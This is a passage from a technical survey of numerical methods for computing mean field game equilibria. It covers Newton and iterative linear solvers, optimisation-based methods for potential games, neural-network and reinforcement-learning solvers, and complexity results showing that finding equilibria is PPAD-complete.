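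Newton's method does not have to form the block either. Iterative solvers such as GMRES need only the product of the matrix with a given vector, which a program can compute without storing the matrix. For a nonlocal cost, the fast Fourier transform computes the block's part of this product. Laurière and Shi leave this to future work, but Zorkot's solver already works without stored matrices. For a smooth two-dimensional game with 64 by 64 points and 512 time steps, it computed more than four million values and densities in five Newton steps and 1,883 seconds. Laurière and Shi's largest system had 360,000 unknowns, and a single Newton step on it took about 1,200 seconds. The times are only roughly comparable because the games and computers differ.

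The choice of iterative solver matters too. *Block Gauss–Seidel* computes δU backward in time with the latest δM, then δM forward with the new δU, and repeats. This is Picard iteration applied to the linearised equations, so it can fail for the same reason as Picard iteration on the original equations. For games without interaction through velocities, whose crowd cost does not fall with density, Zorkot proves that the eigenvalues of the block Gauss–Seidel iteration lie between −μ and 0 for some μ. The iteration then converges without damping exactly when μ < 1, and the best damping factor is 2/(2 + μ).

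| λ | Largest eigenvalue in size | Damped block Gauss–Seidel | GMRES |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2.23 | 52 sweeps | 25 iterations |
| 0 | −1.27 | 28 sweeps | 17 iterations |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | fails | 72 iterations |
| 0.9 | 23.2 | fails | 192 iterations |

Without damping, block Gauss–Seidel diverged in all four cases. When people want to walk with the crowd, an eigenvalue exceeds 1 and damping cannot help. GMRES still converged, using one block Gauss–Seidel sweep per iteration as a *preconditioner* (an approximate solution that speeds up the exact one). In Carlini and Zorkot's test at ν = 0.02, however, plain block Gauss–Seidel converged in 0.9 seconds, while GMRES took 5.9 seconds. Their time horizon was only 0.01, so players had little time to respond to the crowd.

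A good preconditioner can keep the number of iterations low even on fine grids. *On the implementation of a primal-dual algorithm* (2018), by Briceño-Arias and colleagues, uses *multigrid*, which removes the smooth part of the error on coarser grids. The solver averaged 1.6 to 2.6 iterations per linear system on grids of 32³ to 128³ points in space and time, with ν between 0.2 and 0.6. These systems come from an optimisation method rather than Newton's method, so the result suggests, but doesn't establish, that multigrid can keep iterations similarly low for the Newton matrix.

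### Which equilibrium the solver finds

Small residuals show that the program has solved the discrete equations, but a game without monotone costs can have other solutions. Laurière and Shi found an example in an ergodic game with running cost −log m, which draws players to crowds. One stationary equilibrium is a normal distribution around the centre of the interval. They computed a game with horizon 10 and a constant final cost, expecting the crowd to be close to that distribution halfway through. The iteration converged to something else, and did so again with a horizon of 40. They obtained the normal distribution when they used the stationary value function as the final cost instead.

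Zorkot's crowd game has two groups of people in opposite corners of a square, targets in the other two corners, and λ = 0.9. Starting from the solution for λ = 0, Newton's method found a symmetric pattern in which the crowds separate and recombine before they reach the targets. From a direct start on the coarser grid, it found a second pattern, in which people take more direct paths. Both patterns satisfy the discrete equations with residuals below 10⁻¹⁰ and persist on a grid twice as fine. It is not known whether both are equilibria of the continuous game.

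## When can the equilibrium be found by solving an optimisation problem?

Picard iteration and Newton's method work directly on the MFG system. In a *potential game*, that system is also the optimality condition of a minimisation problem, so a program can minimise the objective instead. *Robust mean field control* (2026) and other works call such games *variational*.

### Crowd costs that come from one function

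Recall that the crowd costs of a potential game are derivatives of functions of the distribution. Call these functions 𝓕 for the running cost F and 𝓖 for the terminal cost G. If a small mass ε of players moves from y to x, 𝓕(m) must change by about

ε( F(x, m) − F(y, m) ).

When a small group of players moves, the potential changes by the change in those players' own crowd cost, leaving out their effect on everyone else. If the crowd cost F depends only on the density at the player's own position, the potential is found by integrating F over the density from 0 to m(x), then over position. For F = m(x) this gives ½∫ m² dx, and for F = log m(x) it gives ∫ (m log m − m) dx.

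Now suppose that players affect one another in pairs. A player at x pays φ(x, y) per unit of mass at y, so F(x, m) = ∫ φ(x, y) m(dy), and φ is symmetric, φ(x, y) = φ(y, x). One might try the total cost ∬ φ(x, y) m(dx) m(dy) as the potential. Changing m by a small amount εμ changes this total by

ε ∬ φ(x, y) μ(dx) m(dy) + ε ∬ φ(x, y) m(dx) μ(dy),

plus a term of order ε². By symmetry the two integrals are equal, so the change is 2ε ∫ F dμ, twice what it should be. The potential is therefore

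𝓕(m) = ½ ∬ φ(x, y) m(dx) m(dy).

The factor ½ is needed because the total counts each pair twice, once for each member. Suppose two players each have a cost of 3 when they stand close together and 1 when they are farther apart. If one of them steps away, that player's cost falls by 2. The sum of their costs falls by 4, so half the sum falls by 2, the same as the player's own cost.

The fishing game has this form, with φ = c·a·a′. If all boats fish for a, the potential, including the cost of effort and the basic catch, is a²/2 − a + c·a²/2. It is smallest at the equilibrium, a = 1/(1 + c). Without the factor ½ on the last term, the minimum would be at the planner's choice, 1/(1 + 2c).

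If φ is not symmetric, as with smoke that drifts downwind, the derivative of 𝓕 contains the average of φ(x, y) and φ(y, x), which is not the term in the player's objective. Achdou and Laurière point out that games in which the crowd makes moving harder never have a potential of this kind, because their Hamiltonians are not separable. Games in which players react to one another's speeds often lack one too, but there are exceptions. *A variational mean field game of controls with free final time* (Mazanti, Pfeiffer and Sadeghi Arjmand, 2026) studies crowds that try to reach a target and interact in pairs through both positions and velocities, and proves that the equilibria are the critical points of a potential.

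### Deriving the MFG system from a minimum

The optimisation problem is to choose a density m and a velocity α at every point and time that minimise

∫₀ᵀ ∫ ½|α|² m dx dt + ∫₀ᵀ 𝓕(mₜ) dt + 𝓖(m_T),

subject to ∂ₜm − νΔm + div(mα) = 0 and m(0) = m₀.

Give the constraint a multiplier u(t, x): multiply the left-hand side of the Fokker–Planck equation by u, integrate, and subtract the result from the objective. Integration by parts moves the derivatives onto u and gives

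∫₀ᵀ ∫ m( ½|α|² + α·Du + ∂ₜu + νΔu ) dx dt + ∫₀ᵀ 𝓕(mₜ) dt + 𝓖(m_T) − ∫ u(T, x) m_T dx + ∫ u(0, x) m₀ dx.

At a minimum, small changes in α, m or m_T must leave this expression unchanged to first order. Wherever there are players, this means:

- For α, the condition is m(α + Du) = 0, so α = −Du.
- For m, it is ½|α|² + α·Du + ∂ₜu + νΔu + F(x, mₜ) = 0. Inserting α = −Du turns this into the HJB equation.
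- For m_T, it is u(T, x) = G(x, m_T).

These equations and the constraint form the MFG system, and the multiplier u is the value function. This is because u(t, x) is the increase in the objective per unit of a small mass added at x at time t, which here is the lowest expected cost of a player who starts there.

Every minimiser is therefore an equilibrium, but some equilibria may not be minimisers. In the two-state game, for example, two of the three equilibria are local minima of the potential, and the third is a local maximum between them. A method that only decreases the potential can end at either minimum, but it moves away from the maximum.

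### The planner minimises something else

Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Generalized conditional gradient and learning in potential mean field games*, call the potential problem a mean field control problem, and *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching* (2025) uses "potential MFG" and "mean-field control" for the same problem. The potential problem does control the whole distribution, but the name is confusing because a planner who cares about the players' average cost would use the total crowd cost they incur, ∫ F(x, m) m dx, instead of 𝓕(m).

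For pair costs, the planner's term is 2𝓕(m), so the planner's optimum is the equilibrium of a game with crowd costs twice as high. In the static crowding game with cost x²/2 + m(x), the planner therefore spreads the players out as far as they would spread themselves if the cost were x²/2 + 2m(x). If log m(x) replaces m(x), the planner's term is ∫ m log m dx, which differs from the potential only by a constant, the total mass 1, so the equilibrium is also the planner's optimum.

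### From velocity to momentum

Even for a well-behaved potential, the problem above is not convex in m and α. The kinetic energy m|α|²/2 is zero at (m, α) = (0, 2) and at (2, 0), but it is ½ at their midpoint (1, 1). The constraint also contains the product mα. Replacing the velocity by the momentum w = mα removes both obstacles. The problem is then to minimise

If the running and terminal costs that depend on the population are the derivatives of functionals 𝓕 and 𝓖 with respect to its density m, an equilibrium can be found by minimising ∫₀ᵀ ∫ |w|²/(2m) dx dt + ∫₀ᵀ 𝓕(mₜ) dt + 𝓖(m_T) over m and w, subject to ∂ₜm − νΔm + div w = 0 and m(0) = m₀. Here w is the density multiplied by the players' velocity.

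The constraint is now linear, and |w|²/(2m) is convex in the pair (m, w), if we set it to zero when m and w are both zero and to infinity when m is zero but w is not. For example, a density of 1 moving right at speed 1 and a density of 3 moving left at speed 1 give the pairs (1, 1) and (3, −3). Their energies are 0.5 and 1.5, with a mean of 1. The average pair, (2, −1), has an energy of only 0.25 because the opposite momenta partly cancel.

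The whole objective is convex if 𝓕 and 𝓖 are convex, which follows from the Lasry–Lions condition. Every equilibrium is then a global minimiser.

Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier used this change of variable for *optimal transport*, the problem of moving one distribution onto another with the least average squared distance. The minimum in their version is that average divided by 2T, so shifting a pile of sand by a distance of 2 in one unit of time gives a minimum of 2. A potential mean field game adds noise and crowd costs, and it replaces the fixed final density with a terminal cost, so players can choose where to end up.

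### A primal-dual method, step by step

Achdou and Laurière show that the minimisation problem, discretised on a grid with separate momenta to the right and to the left, has exactly the upwind scheme's discrete HJB and Fokker–Planck equations, given earlier, as its optimality conditions. Optimisation and Newton's method therefore solve the same discrete problem.

The method of Antonin Chambolle and Thomas Pock alternates between the constraint and the objective. Let σ = (m, w) contain all the densities and momenta on the grid, and let Θ(σ) be the discrete objective. A second vector p of the same size converges to (−∂ₜu − νΔu, −Du), which reveals the value function. With σ̃ = σ at the start and step sizes r and s whose product is below 1, each round has three steps:

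1. Let z = σ̃ − p/s. Find the pair z̄ closest to z that satisfies the discrete Fokker–Planck equation and starts from m₀. Set p = s(z̄ − z).
2. Replace σ by the minimiser of Θ(σ) + |σ − (σ_old + r·p)|²/(2r).
3. Set σ̃ = 2σ − σ_old.

Step 1 requires solving one linear system for all points and times together. The system discretises the operator −∂ₜₜ + ν²Δ² − Δ, which contains fourth derivatives in space. The system's condition number grows like h⁻⁴, so halving the grid spacing h makes it sixteen times larger and slows the convergence of iterative solvers. A multigrid preconditioner fixes this if it coarsens the grid only in space. Coarsening in time as well works badly because the equation links neighbouring positions much more strongly than neighbouring times.

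Step 2 splits into a separate small problem at each grid point if the crowd cost is local. Suppose that F = m, r = 1, and σ_old + r·p equals (1.5, 2) at some point. The program minimises

w²/(2m) + m²/2 + ½(m − 1.5)² + ½(w − 2)²,

and the answer is (1, 1). If the proposed density is negative and the proposed momentum is zero, the answer is (0, 0), so the new density is never negative. Step 3 takes almost no time.

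Achdou and Laurière report times for a game in a periodic square, where players want to be in certain places and pay a crowding cost of m²:

| Points in space and time | ν | Rounds | Total time | Time for step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64³ | 0.6 | 20 | 116 s | 12 s |
| 64³ | 0.046 | 39 | 225 s | 23 s |
| 128³ | 0.6 | 20 | 921 s | 107 s |
| 128³ | 0.046 | 42 | 1,982 s | 260 s |

The number of rounds hardly depends on the grid but doubles at the lower viscosity. Step 2 takes most of the time, and many processors could share the work because it treats every grid point separately.

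Benamou and Guillaume Carlier first used an optimisation method of this family for mean field games. Their *augmented Lagrangian* method works on the dual problem, whose unknown is u. It introduces a separate variable q to represent the derivatives of u and, as Laurière describes, adds a penalty proportional to the squared mismatch between them. Each round solves a fourth-order linear system for u, then a small problem for q at every grid point, and then corrects m and w in proportion to the remaining mismatch. The step for q is harder than Chambolle and Pock's pointwise step because it involves a transform of the potential that often has no explicit formula.

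Both methods provably converge for convex potentials. Newton's method with continuation has no general convergence proof, but Achdou and Laurière find it generally much faster where either approach applies.

### Best responses that go downhill

The *generalised conditional gradient* method uses the HJB and Fokker–Planck solvers that a program for Picard iteration already has. Given a candidate (m̄, w̄), it keeps the kinetic energy as it is and replaces the potentials by their linear approximations, so that 𝓕(m) becomes ∫ F(x, m̄) m dx plus a constant. The crowd costs are now fixed functions of time and position, so the minimiser (mₖ, wₖ) is the population's best response to m̄. The method then moves a fraction δₖ of the way toward it:

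(m̄, w̄) ← (1 − δₖ)(m̄, w̄) + δₖ(mₖ, wₖ).

With δₖ = 1/(k + 1) this is fictitious play, and with a constant δₖ it is damped Picard iteration. The potential provides a better way to choose the step. A line search evaluates the objective at several points between the candidate and the best response, without solving any further differential equations, and picks the point with the lowest value. In the fishing game, an exact line search automatically selects the ideal damping factor 1/(1 + c) and reaches the equilibrium in one round.

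When a game has a potential, Lavigne and Pfeiffer show that exploitability equals the gap between the objective and a lower bound from the dual problem, so it limits how far the objective can be above its minimum, even if the minimum is unknown. In the fishing game with c = 2.5, if all boats fish for 0.3, exploitability is 0.00125 and the potential is only 0.00036 above its minimum.

For games with noise and bounded, monotone crowd costs, Lavigne and Pfeiffer prove that with steps of p/(k + p), the distance to the minimum shrinks at least as fast as k^(−p). Fictitious play is the case p = 1. With a line search, the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor in each round. In an earlier version of the paper, Bonnans, Lavigne and Pfeiffer (2021) proved a rate of 1/k for the potential with steps of 2/(k + 2), and 1/√k for the exploitability.

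### Rates that include the grid

Those rates assume that one solves the differential equations exactly. Nakamura and Saito bound the errors from the grid and from the iteration together. They use the Hopf–Cole transform to write the density as a product of two functions that solve linear equations, and put these equations on a grid. With steps of k₂/(k + k₁) and sufficiently smooth solutions, the error in the density after k rounds is at most

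C(k)·(Δt + Δx) + C′/(k + k₁)^b,

where Δx is the grid spacing. In one dimension b = k₂/2, so fictitious play has b = ½ and larger steps do better. In three dimensions the theorem gives b below ½, however large k₂ is. If no external drift acts on the players and the crowd cost is local, Δx improves to Δx². Without the smoothness assumption, the grid error shrinks more slowly.

The weak point is C(k), which the proof allows to grow like a power of k. On a fixed grid, the bound therefore gets worse after some number of rounds, and it guarantees convergence only if the grid is refined as the iteration continues. Nakamura and Saito's experiments remained stable without this refinement, so the growth may come from the proof rather than the method. Their analysis treats the grid as a source of errors that accumulate over the rounds. *A mesh-independent method for second-order potential mean field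 games* (2023) uses a grid scheme that preserves the potential structure, and its convergence constants do not depend on the grid.

Nakamura and Saito's theorem also requires quadratic effort costs and a bounded, monotone crowd cost with a potential. Their scheme is explicit, so it needs very short time steps on fine grids, and it does not preserve total mass exactly.

### Games without a potential

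An approximate potential can still help. In an *α-potential game*, which Guo and Laurière describe for finitely many players, when one player deviates, their cost and the potential change by the same amount, up to an error of α. A global optimum of the potential is then an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than α by deviating.

For finitely many states and actions, Xin Guo, Anran Hu and Junzi Zhang found an optimisation problem that needs no potential at all. Its main unknown is the *occupation measure* μₜ(x, a), the share of all players who are in state x and choose action a at time t. Two further unknowns are a value uₜ(x) for every state and a number zₜ(x, a) ≥ 0 for every action. An equilibrium satisfies three conditions:

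- The occupation measure starts from m₀ and obeys the forward recursion for the population.
- The *Bellman slack* zₜ(x, a) equals c(x, a, μₜ) + Σ_y P(y | x, a, μₜ) uₜ₊₁(y) − uₜ(x), without the sum at the final time.
- The sum of zₜ(x, a)·μₜ(x, a) over all times, states and actions is zero.

If u is the value function, the slack is the extra cost of choosing a now and acting optimally afterwards. The third condition then means that nobody chooses a suboptimal action. Conversely, by linear programming duality, the three conditions together imply an equilibrium.

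The method, called MF-OMO, minimises the squared errors in the first two conditions plus the sum in the third. It requires each μₜ to be a probability distribution and bounds u and z using the largest possible cost, so the search set is bounded. The objective is never negative, and it is zero exactly at the equilibria. If one computes μ from a strategy and u and z from the resulting crowd, the squared errors are zero and the objective equals the strategy's exploitability.

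If people in the two-room example from the discussion of monotonicity like company, so that each person's cost is minus the share of people in their room, there are three equilibria: everyone in one room, everyone in the other, and an even split. At a 60–40 split, the best cost is −0.6, the slack of the emptier room is 0.2, and the objective is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. From there, gradient descent with small steps ends at the even split, where even a damped Picard iteration would not settle. From a 90–10 split, gradient descent ends with everyone in the fuller room.

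Guo and Laurière tested this on a larger game, in which a herd chooses among five places and does best by staying together in one of three of them. They started 20 runs near each of the three equilibria. When runs started within a distance of 0.05 of an equilibrium, 65% to 75% reached it, and nearly all the others reached one of the other two. When runs started within a distance of 1, only 25% to 45% reached the nearby equilibrium.

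The objective is not convex, because it multiplies unknowns by one another. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a local minimum that is not an equilibrium, which can be recognised by its positive objective value. The convergence theorem covers only starting points close enough to an equilibrium. From there, gradient descent with small enough steps reduces the exploitability to zero if the costs and transition probabilities are smooth and satisfy a mild regularity condition. The theorem gives no convergence rate and no way to find such a starting point.

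The problem is also larger than the original one. For a concert room with 225 cells, five actions and 21 points in time, it has about 52,000 unknowns, compared with 4,725 densities.

In an epidemic game, however, MF-OMO did better than methods that alternate between updating the crowd and the players' response. Healthy players decide whether to go out, and their risk of infection rises with the share of infected people, so the crowd affects the transitions and the Lasry–Lions theory does not apply. Guo and Laurière gave all the methods similar computing time. Over 50 time steps, only MF-OMO with Adam, a gradient method that adapts its step sizes, reduced the exploitability to below 1% of its initial value. Over 100 steps, two other gradient methods applied to the same objective also reached that level, but fictitious play and online mirror descent did not.

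If the costs are linear in the crowd and the transitions do not depend on it, one can in principle find every equilibrium. For each time, state and action, either the slack or the share of players must be zero. Choosing which one is zero in each case leaves a linear program, which is easy to solve. With two states, two actions and three points in time there are 2¹² = 4,096 such programs, but the concert room would have about 2^23,625.

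## What can neural networks and reinforcement learning do when a grid is too large?

The state of a quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, has twelve dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. A grid with ten points along each axis would need 10¹² points at every time step. Solvers for such games instead store the value function in a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights. *Training* changes the weights step by step to reduce a chosen measure of error, the *loss*. A network grows far more slowly with the dimension than a grid does. With 1,000 coordinates and layers of 1,000 units, each layer has about a million weights.

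In other problems, nobody can write down the equations. A city may have a traffic simulator that returns a driver's next position and delay, but no formula for either. Reinforcement learning finds strategies by trial and error, using the simulator's outputs.

### Training on the errors in the equations

The most direct approach uses one network for u and another for m. The program inserts the networks into the HJB and Fokker–Planck equations at random times and positions, then trains them to reduce the sum of the squared residuals and the squared errors in the initial and terminal conditions. Justin Sirignano and Konstantinos Spiliopoulos published a method of this kind for general differential equations, the *deep Galerkin method*, in 2018.

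The density is hard for a neural network to learn in many dimensions. In 100 dimensions, the standard normal density is about 10⁻⁴⁰ at its peak. A network that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the Fokker–Planck equation exactly and misses this initial density by at most about 10⁻⁴⁰, so its loss is practically zero even though it is wrong. Many solvers therefore represent the crowd by sampled players instead of a density.

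A network can also have a small loss when its value function is wrong. In the earlier example, a player pays ½ per unit of time, plus effort, until they reach one of two exits, which we now place at −1 and 1. Without noise the HJB equation is |u′|²/2 = ½, and the value function is 1 − |x|. But |x| − 1 also satisfies the equation, except at 0. A smooth network close to |x| − 1 violates the equation only in a tiny interval around 0, where random points rarely fall, so its loss can be small even though it assigns negative costs to a player whose costs are never negative.

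With noise, the HJB equation also contains the Laplacian, which in 1,000 dimensions is a sum of 1,000 second derivatives at every sampled point.

### Simulating players to the final time

The forward-backward stochastic equations avoid both the density and the second derivatives. One network gives the slope Z at each time and position, and another gives the starting value Y₀ for each starting position. The program simulates many players in small steps:

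Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ − ZₙΔt + √(2ν) ΔBₙ

Yₙ₊₁ = Yₙ − ( |Zₙ|²/2 + F(Xₙ, mₙ) )Δt + √(2ν) Zₙ·ΔBₙ

Here mₙ is the empirical measure of the simulated players. Y should equal G(X_T, m_T) at the final time, so the loss is the average squared difference between them. Jiequn Han, Arnulf Jentzen and Weinan E introduced this approach for differential equations in 2018, and Han, Ruimeng Hu and Jihao Long extended it in 2024 to equations that depend on the distribution of their own solution.

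The game with terminal cost x·M_T, in which the players' average position starts at 1 and everyone moves at velocity −½ in equilibrium, shows why this works. Let ν = ½ and T = 1, and suppose the first network returns the same slope z everywhere. The players then move at velocity −z, and their average position ends at 1 − z. Over the whole period, the noise B adds z·B to Y and (1 − z)·B to the terminal cost. No choice of Y₀ can remove the difference of (2z − 1)·B, so the loss is at least (2z − 1)² and can reach zero only at the equilibrium slope, z = ½.

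If ν were zero, some Y₀ would make the loss zero for every z, so training could not determine the strategy. Games without noise need another condition, such as the ordinary differential equation for the slope. In this game the slope is constant and must equal 1 − z at the final time, which again gives z = ½.

### Minimising the potential

For games with a potential, a program can minimise the variational objective directly. In 2020, Lars Ruthotto, Stanley Osher and colleagues did this in up to 100 dimensions. They moved sampled players along paths that a network produced and calculated the density only at the players' positions, using how much nearby paths spread apart. They checked their two-dimensional results against a grid-based solution.

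APAC-Net, which Alex Tong Lin and colleagues published in 2021, uses the saddle-point form of the problem. It trains one network for the value function and another that turns random numbers into player positions. Training alternates between the two, with one maximising an objective and the other minimising it. The method allows noise and also reached 100 dimensions.

### Ten thousand dimensions

Recent work has reached much higher dimensions, at least on games with simple solutions. In *Deep Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Mean-Field Games with Regenerative Reformulation*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) solve games in up to 10,000 dimensions. They point out that simulating whole paths is slow when time steps are short, because the steps must be computed one after another.

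The program keeps about a million simulated players, each with their own time and position. In each of 9,000 rounds it moves a tenth of them forward by one time step, and players who reach the final time start again from m₀. Together the players approximate the crowd at all times. To enforce the dynamic programming equation over one step, the program trains a third network to weight the sampled players so that the error in the equation is as large as possible, and trains the value network to reduce that weighted error. The strategy network learns to minimise the cost of the next step plus the value after it.

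The tests compare the learned value function with an explicit solution of linear-quadratic games, in which players interact through their average position. In three such games, the largest relative error was between 1.3% and 2.1% in one dimension and between 2.9% and 4.3% in 1,000 dimensions. Going from one dimension to 1,000 only doubled the running time, from about 5 minutes to about 10 on eight graphics processors. Solving one of the games in 10,000 dimensions took 88 minutes.

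These tests are easier than the number of dimensions suggests. All players start on one diagonal line, and the reported errors compare the computed value function with the exact one only at time 0 on that line. The noise is also weak. In 1,000 dimensions, it moves a player by about 0.5 over the whole game, while players start up to 31.6 from the origin. The terminal cost also includes a constant of ½ that no strategy can change, which makes relative errors smaller.

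The two games with nonlinear interactions have only two dimensions and no reference solution, although a grid could have provided one. The paper does not prove convergence. It shows that the computation remains feasible in 10,000 dimensions, but its accuracy for a complicated game in that many dimensions is unknown.

### When there is no noise

*Initialization-Driven Neural Generation and Training for High-Dimensional Optimal Control* (Assouli, Gianatti and colleagues, 2025) treats games without noise. It starts from a pair of ordinary differential equations, one for a player's position and one for the slope of the value function. Solving them together gives an optimal path from one starting point without a grid. But the position has a condition at time 0 and the slope has one at time T, and Newton's method usually fails to satisfy both when the initial guess is poor.

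The method goes through three stages:

1. Train a value network roughly, by reducing the residual of the HJB equation.
2. Use its gradient to construct initial guesses, and solve for optimal paths from a sample of starting points.
3. Train the network again on the values and slopes along these paths, and return to stage 2 if needed.

In a control problem with obstacles and no crowd, the solver found paths from 14 of 32 starting points in two dimensions after the first stage, but only 3 in 50 dimensions. It found all 32 after two rounds in two dimensions and three rounds in 50. Arbitrary initial guesses failed for every point.

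For a game, this method computes the best response in each round of fictitious play. Another network is trained to predict the position at time t of a player who starts at x, so the program can generate the crowd without storing every path from earlier rounds.

The main test again has an explicit solution. Players pay half the squared distance to the average position and half their squared speed, so that the average cost in equilibrium is 0.04 for each dimension. Comparing the reported exploitability with this cost gives a less favourable picture than the errors in the value function:

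| Dimensions | Rounds | Relative error in u at time 0 | Exploitability | Exploitability as a share of the equilibrium cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.05% | 0.001 | 3% |
| 10 | 20 | 2% | 0.035 | 9% |
| 50 | 20 | 13% | 0.27 | 14% |
| 100 | 20 | 9% | 2.45 | 61% |

Assouli and colleagues estimate exploitability with their own value network, so part of the estimate may come from errors in that network. In 100 dimensions, the estimate started at 22.7 and was still falling after 20 rounds.

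They also solve a game in which players avoid obstacles and one another. Over 20 rounds, exploitability fell from 0.34 to 0.02 in two dimensions and from 0.59 to 0.08 in ten dimensions. The obstacles and the crowding cost depend only on the first two coordinates, so the ten-dimensional game is not much more complicated than the two-dimensional one.

### Learning from a simulator

Reinforcement learning usually works with discrete time, and in the simplest case with finitely many states and actions. Suppose that a simulator takes a state x, an action a and a crowd, and returns a cost c and a next state y. *Q-learning* keeps a table Q(t, x, a) of the estimated cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. After each sample it makes the update

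Q(t, x, a) ← Q(t, x, a) + λ[ c + min_b Q(t + 1, y, b) − Q(t, x, a) ],

where λ is a small step size. The cheapest action in each row of the table is then an estimate of the best response. To find an equilibrium, the program runs Picard iteration with this learned response and a simulated crowd.

In 2019, Xin Guo, Anran Hu, Renyuan Xu and Junzi Zhang proved convergence for a loop of this kind. They assumed that each round is a contraction, as Banach's theorem requires, meaning that it brings any two guesses about the crowd closer together. Each round then shrinks the learning errors from earlier rounds, so the total error stays bounded.

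Kai Cui and Heinz Koeppl objected in 2021 that this contraction assumption almost never holds in finite games. With finitely many states, actions and times, there are only finitely many strategies that don't randomise. If the program breaks ties by a fixed rule, its best response always comes from a finite list, so it can generate only finitely many crowds. A contraction is continuous, and any crowd can be changed gradually into any other, so a contraction that takes finitely many values must be constant. The assumption therefore holds only if players respond in the same way to every crowd.

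### Smoothing the response

Cui and Koeppl's remedy is *entropy regularisation*, which adds a reward for randomising. For a single choice among actions with costs c(a), the player minimises

Σₐ π(a)c(a) + τ Σₐ π(a) log π(a),

and the solution is to choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(−c(a)/τ). The temperature τ sets the strength of the reward. Responses now change gradually with the crowd, and for a large enough τ the loop is a contraction. But the result is an equilibrium of a game with different costs.

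Suppose the hall's right exit has a cost 0.2 higher than the left one because it is farther away. If a share p of the crowd goes left, the left and right exits have costs p and 1.2 − p, so the equilibrium is p = 0.6. With τ = 1, the iteration converges without damping, but to p = 0.533. At that point, a player could lower their expected cost by 0.062, about a tenth of the equilibrium cost, by always choosing the left exit.

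With τ = 0.05 the result is p = 0.591, and the possible saving is only 0.0075. But a small change in the expected share can now change the response by up to ten times as much, so the undamped loop is no longer a contraction. According to a formula that Guo and Laurière derive for such games, damping makes the loop a contraction again if ω is below 0.18. Lower temperatures therefore reduce the bias but require smaller steps.

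Contraction also does not guarantee fast learning. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, compile the known bounds on the number of samples. One bound for Q-learning grows like ε^(−4|A|), where ε is the permitted error and |A| the number of actions. With five actions, reducing the error tenfold multiplies this bound by 10²⁰. Later bounds for other methods, also for regularised games, grow like ε⁻⁴ or ε⁻².

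### Averaging when the strategy is a network

When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can represent the Q function or the strategy. Fictitious play and online mirror descent are then harder to use, because fictitious play averages past strategies and online mirror descent sums past Q functions. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their outputs. Storing every past network works, but memory and evaluation time grow with each round.

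Laurière, Sarah Perrin and colleagues published solutions to both problems in 2022. For fictitious play, their program stores samples of the states and actions from each round and trains one network to imitate the mixture. Rounds in which the crowd visited a state more often contribute more samples of that state, so the samples already weight the rounds correctly.

For mirror descent, the sum does not have to be stored separately, because the current strategy already contains it. Since πₖ is proportional to exp(−Sₖ/τ), adding ηQₖ to the sum is the same as setting

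πₖ₊₁(a | t, x) proportional to πₖ(a | t, x) · exp(−ηQₖ(t, x, a)/τ).

For example, if two actions have probability ½ each and costs of 0.8 and 0.6, then with η = τ = 1 the new probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. The program trains a single network on costs that include the logarithm of the current strategy. In the paper's experiments, both methods reached lower exploitability than earlier deep-learning methods.

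Measuring exploitability is difficult because it requires a best response. If a network learns that response imperfectly, the strategy looks better than it is. Small test games avoid this problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares two methods on a linear-quadratic game in which players observe only part of the state. It calculates the best response by dynamic programming, against the crowd that the final strategy generates, and uses ten training runs per method. It chooses each method's learning rate by final exploitability, so the reported results favour both methods.

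A strategy network can also take the crowd's distribution as an input. Guo and Laurière describe this as a separate line of research that aims to train one strategy for many starting distributions, or for games in which common noise makes the distribution random.

### How hard it can be to find an equilibrium

Without contraction, monotonicity or a potential, there may be no fast general method. Yardim and colleagues show this using the complexity class PPAD. Its standard problem is set in a huge network of one-way links, where each node has at most one link in and one link out. Given a node where a path starts, there must be another node where a path ends, and the task is to find one. A short rule gives the links of any node, but following the path may take exponentially many steps. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is exactly as hard, or *PPAD-complete*. Researchers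 believe that no algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size.

Yardim and colleagues prove that three problems about mean field games are PPAD-complete:

- *Finding a stable crowd.* In a stationary game, fix everyone's strategy and look for a distribution that it leaves unchanged. If the transitions depend on the crowd, this is already PPAD-complete, before anyone optimises.
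- *Two time steps.* Here the transitions do not depend on the crowd, and the rewards are built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima of the population shares. Finding a strategy whose exploitability is below a small constant divided by the number of states is still PPAD-complete.
- *Linear rewards.* Even if rewards are linear in the population shares, two time steps are enough. The proof requires the permitted error to be part of the problem, so it leaves room for methods that are fast when a moderate error is acceptable.

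The proof for linear rewards encodes an ordinary two-player game as a mean field game. Half of the population starts in one state and acts as the first player, and the other half acts as the second. In the first step, everyone moves to a state representing one of their player's options. In the second, they receive that option's average payoff against the other half's choices. Each payoff is linear in the population shares, and in equilibrium the choices of the two halves form a Nash equilibrium of the two-player game.

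This construction also shows how monotonicity helps. If one half's gain is always the other half's loss, the Lasry–Lions integral is zero. Two-player games of this kind are easy to solve with a linear program.

The results rule out a fast method that works for every game with smooth costs and transitions, unless all PPAD problems are easy. They concern the worst case, so a typical model of traffic or crowds may not be hard to solve.

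### When a million players are too few

The other half of the study asks whether the mean field equilibrium is useful to N players once someone has found it. Let H be the number of time steps, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can increase the difference between two crowds that use the same strategy. If every player uses the mean field strategy, the most that one of them can gain is at most a constant times

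H²(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N),

or H³/√N when L = 1. For L above 1 this grows exponentially with the horizon. Yardim and colleagues prove that some games really do behave this way.

The example has six states and two actions. At the start, half the players are on the left and half on the right. Every second step, each player moves to a side at random, with probabilities that depend on how many players were on each side. An imbalance between the sides grows fivefold each time, until everyone is on the same side. In the limit of infinitely many players, the split stays exactly even. The unique equilibrium strategy is then to choose both actions with equal probability.

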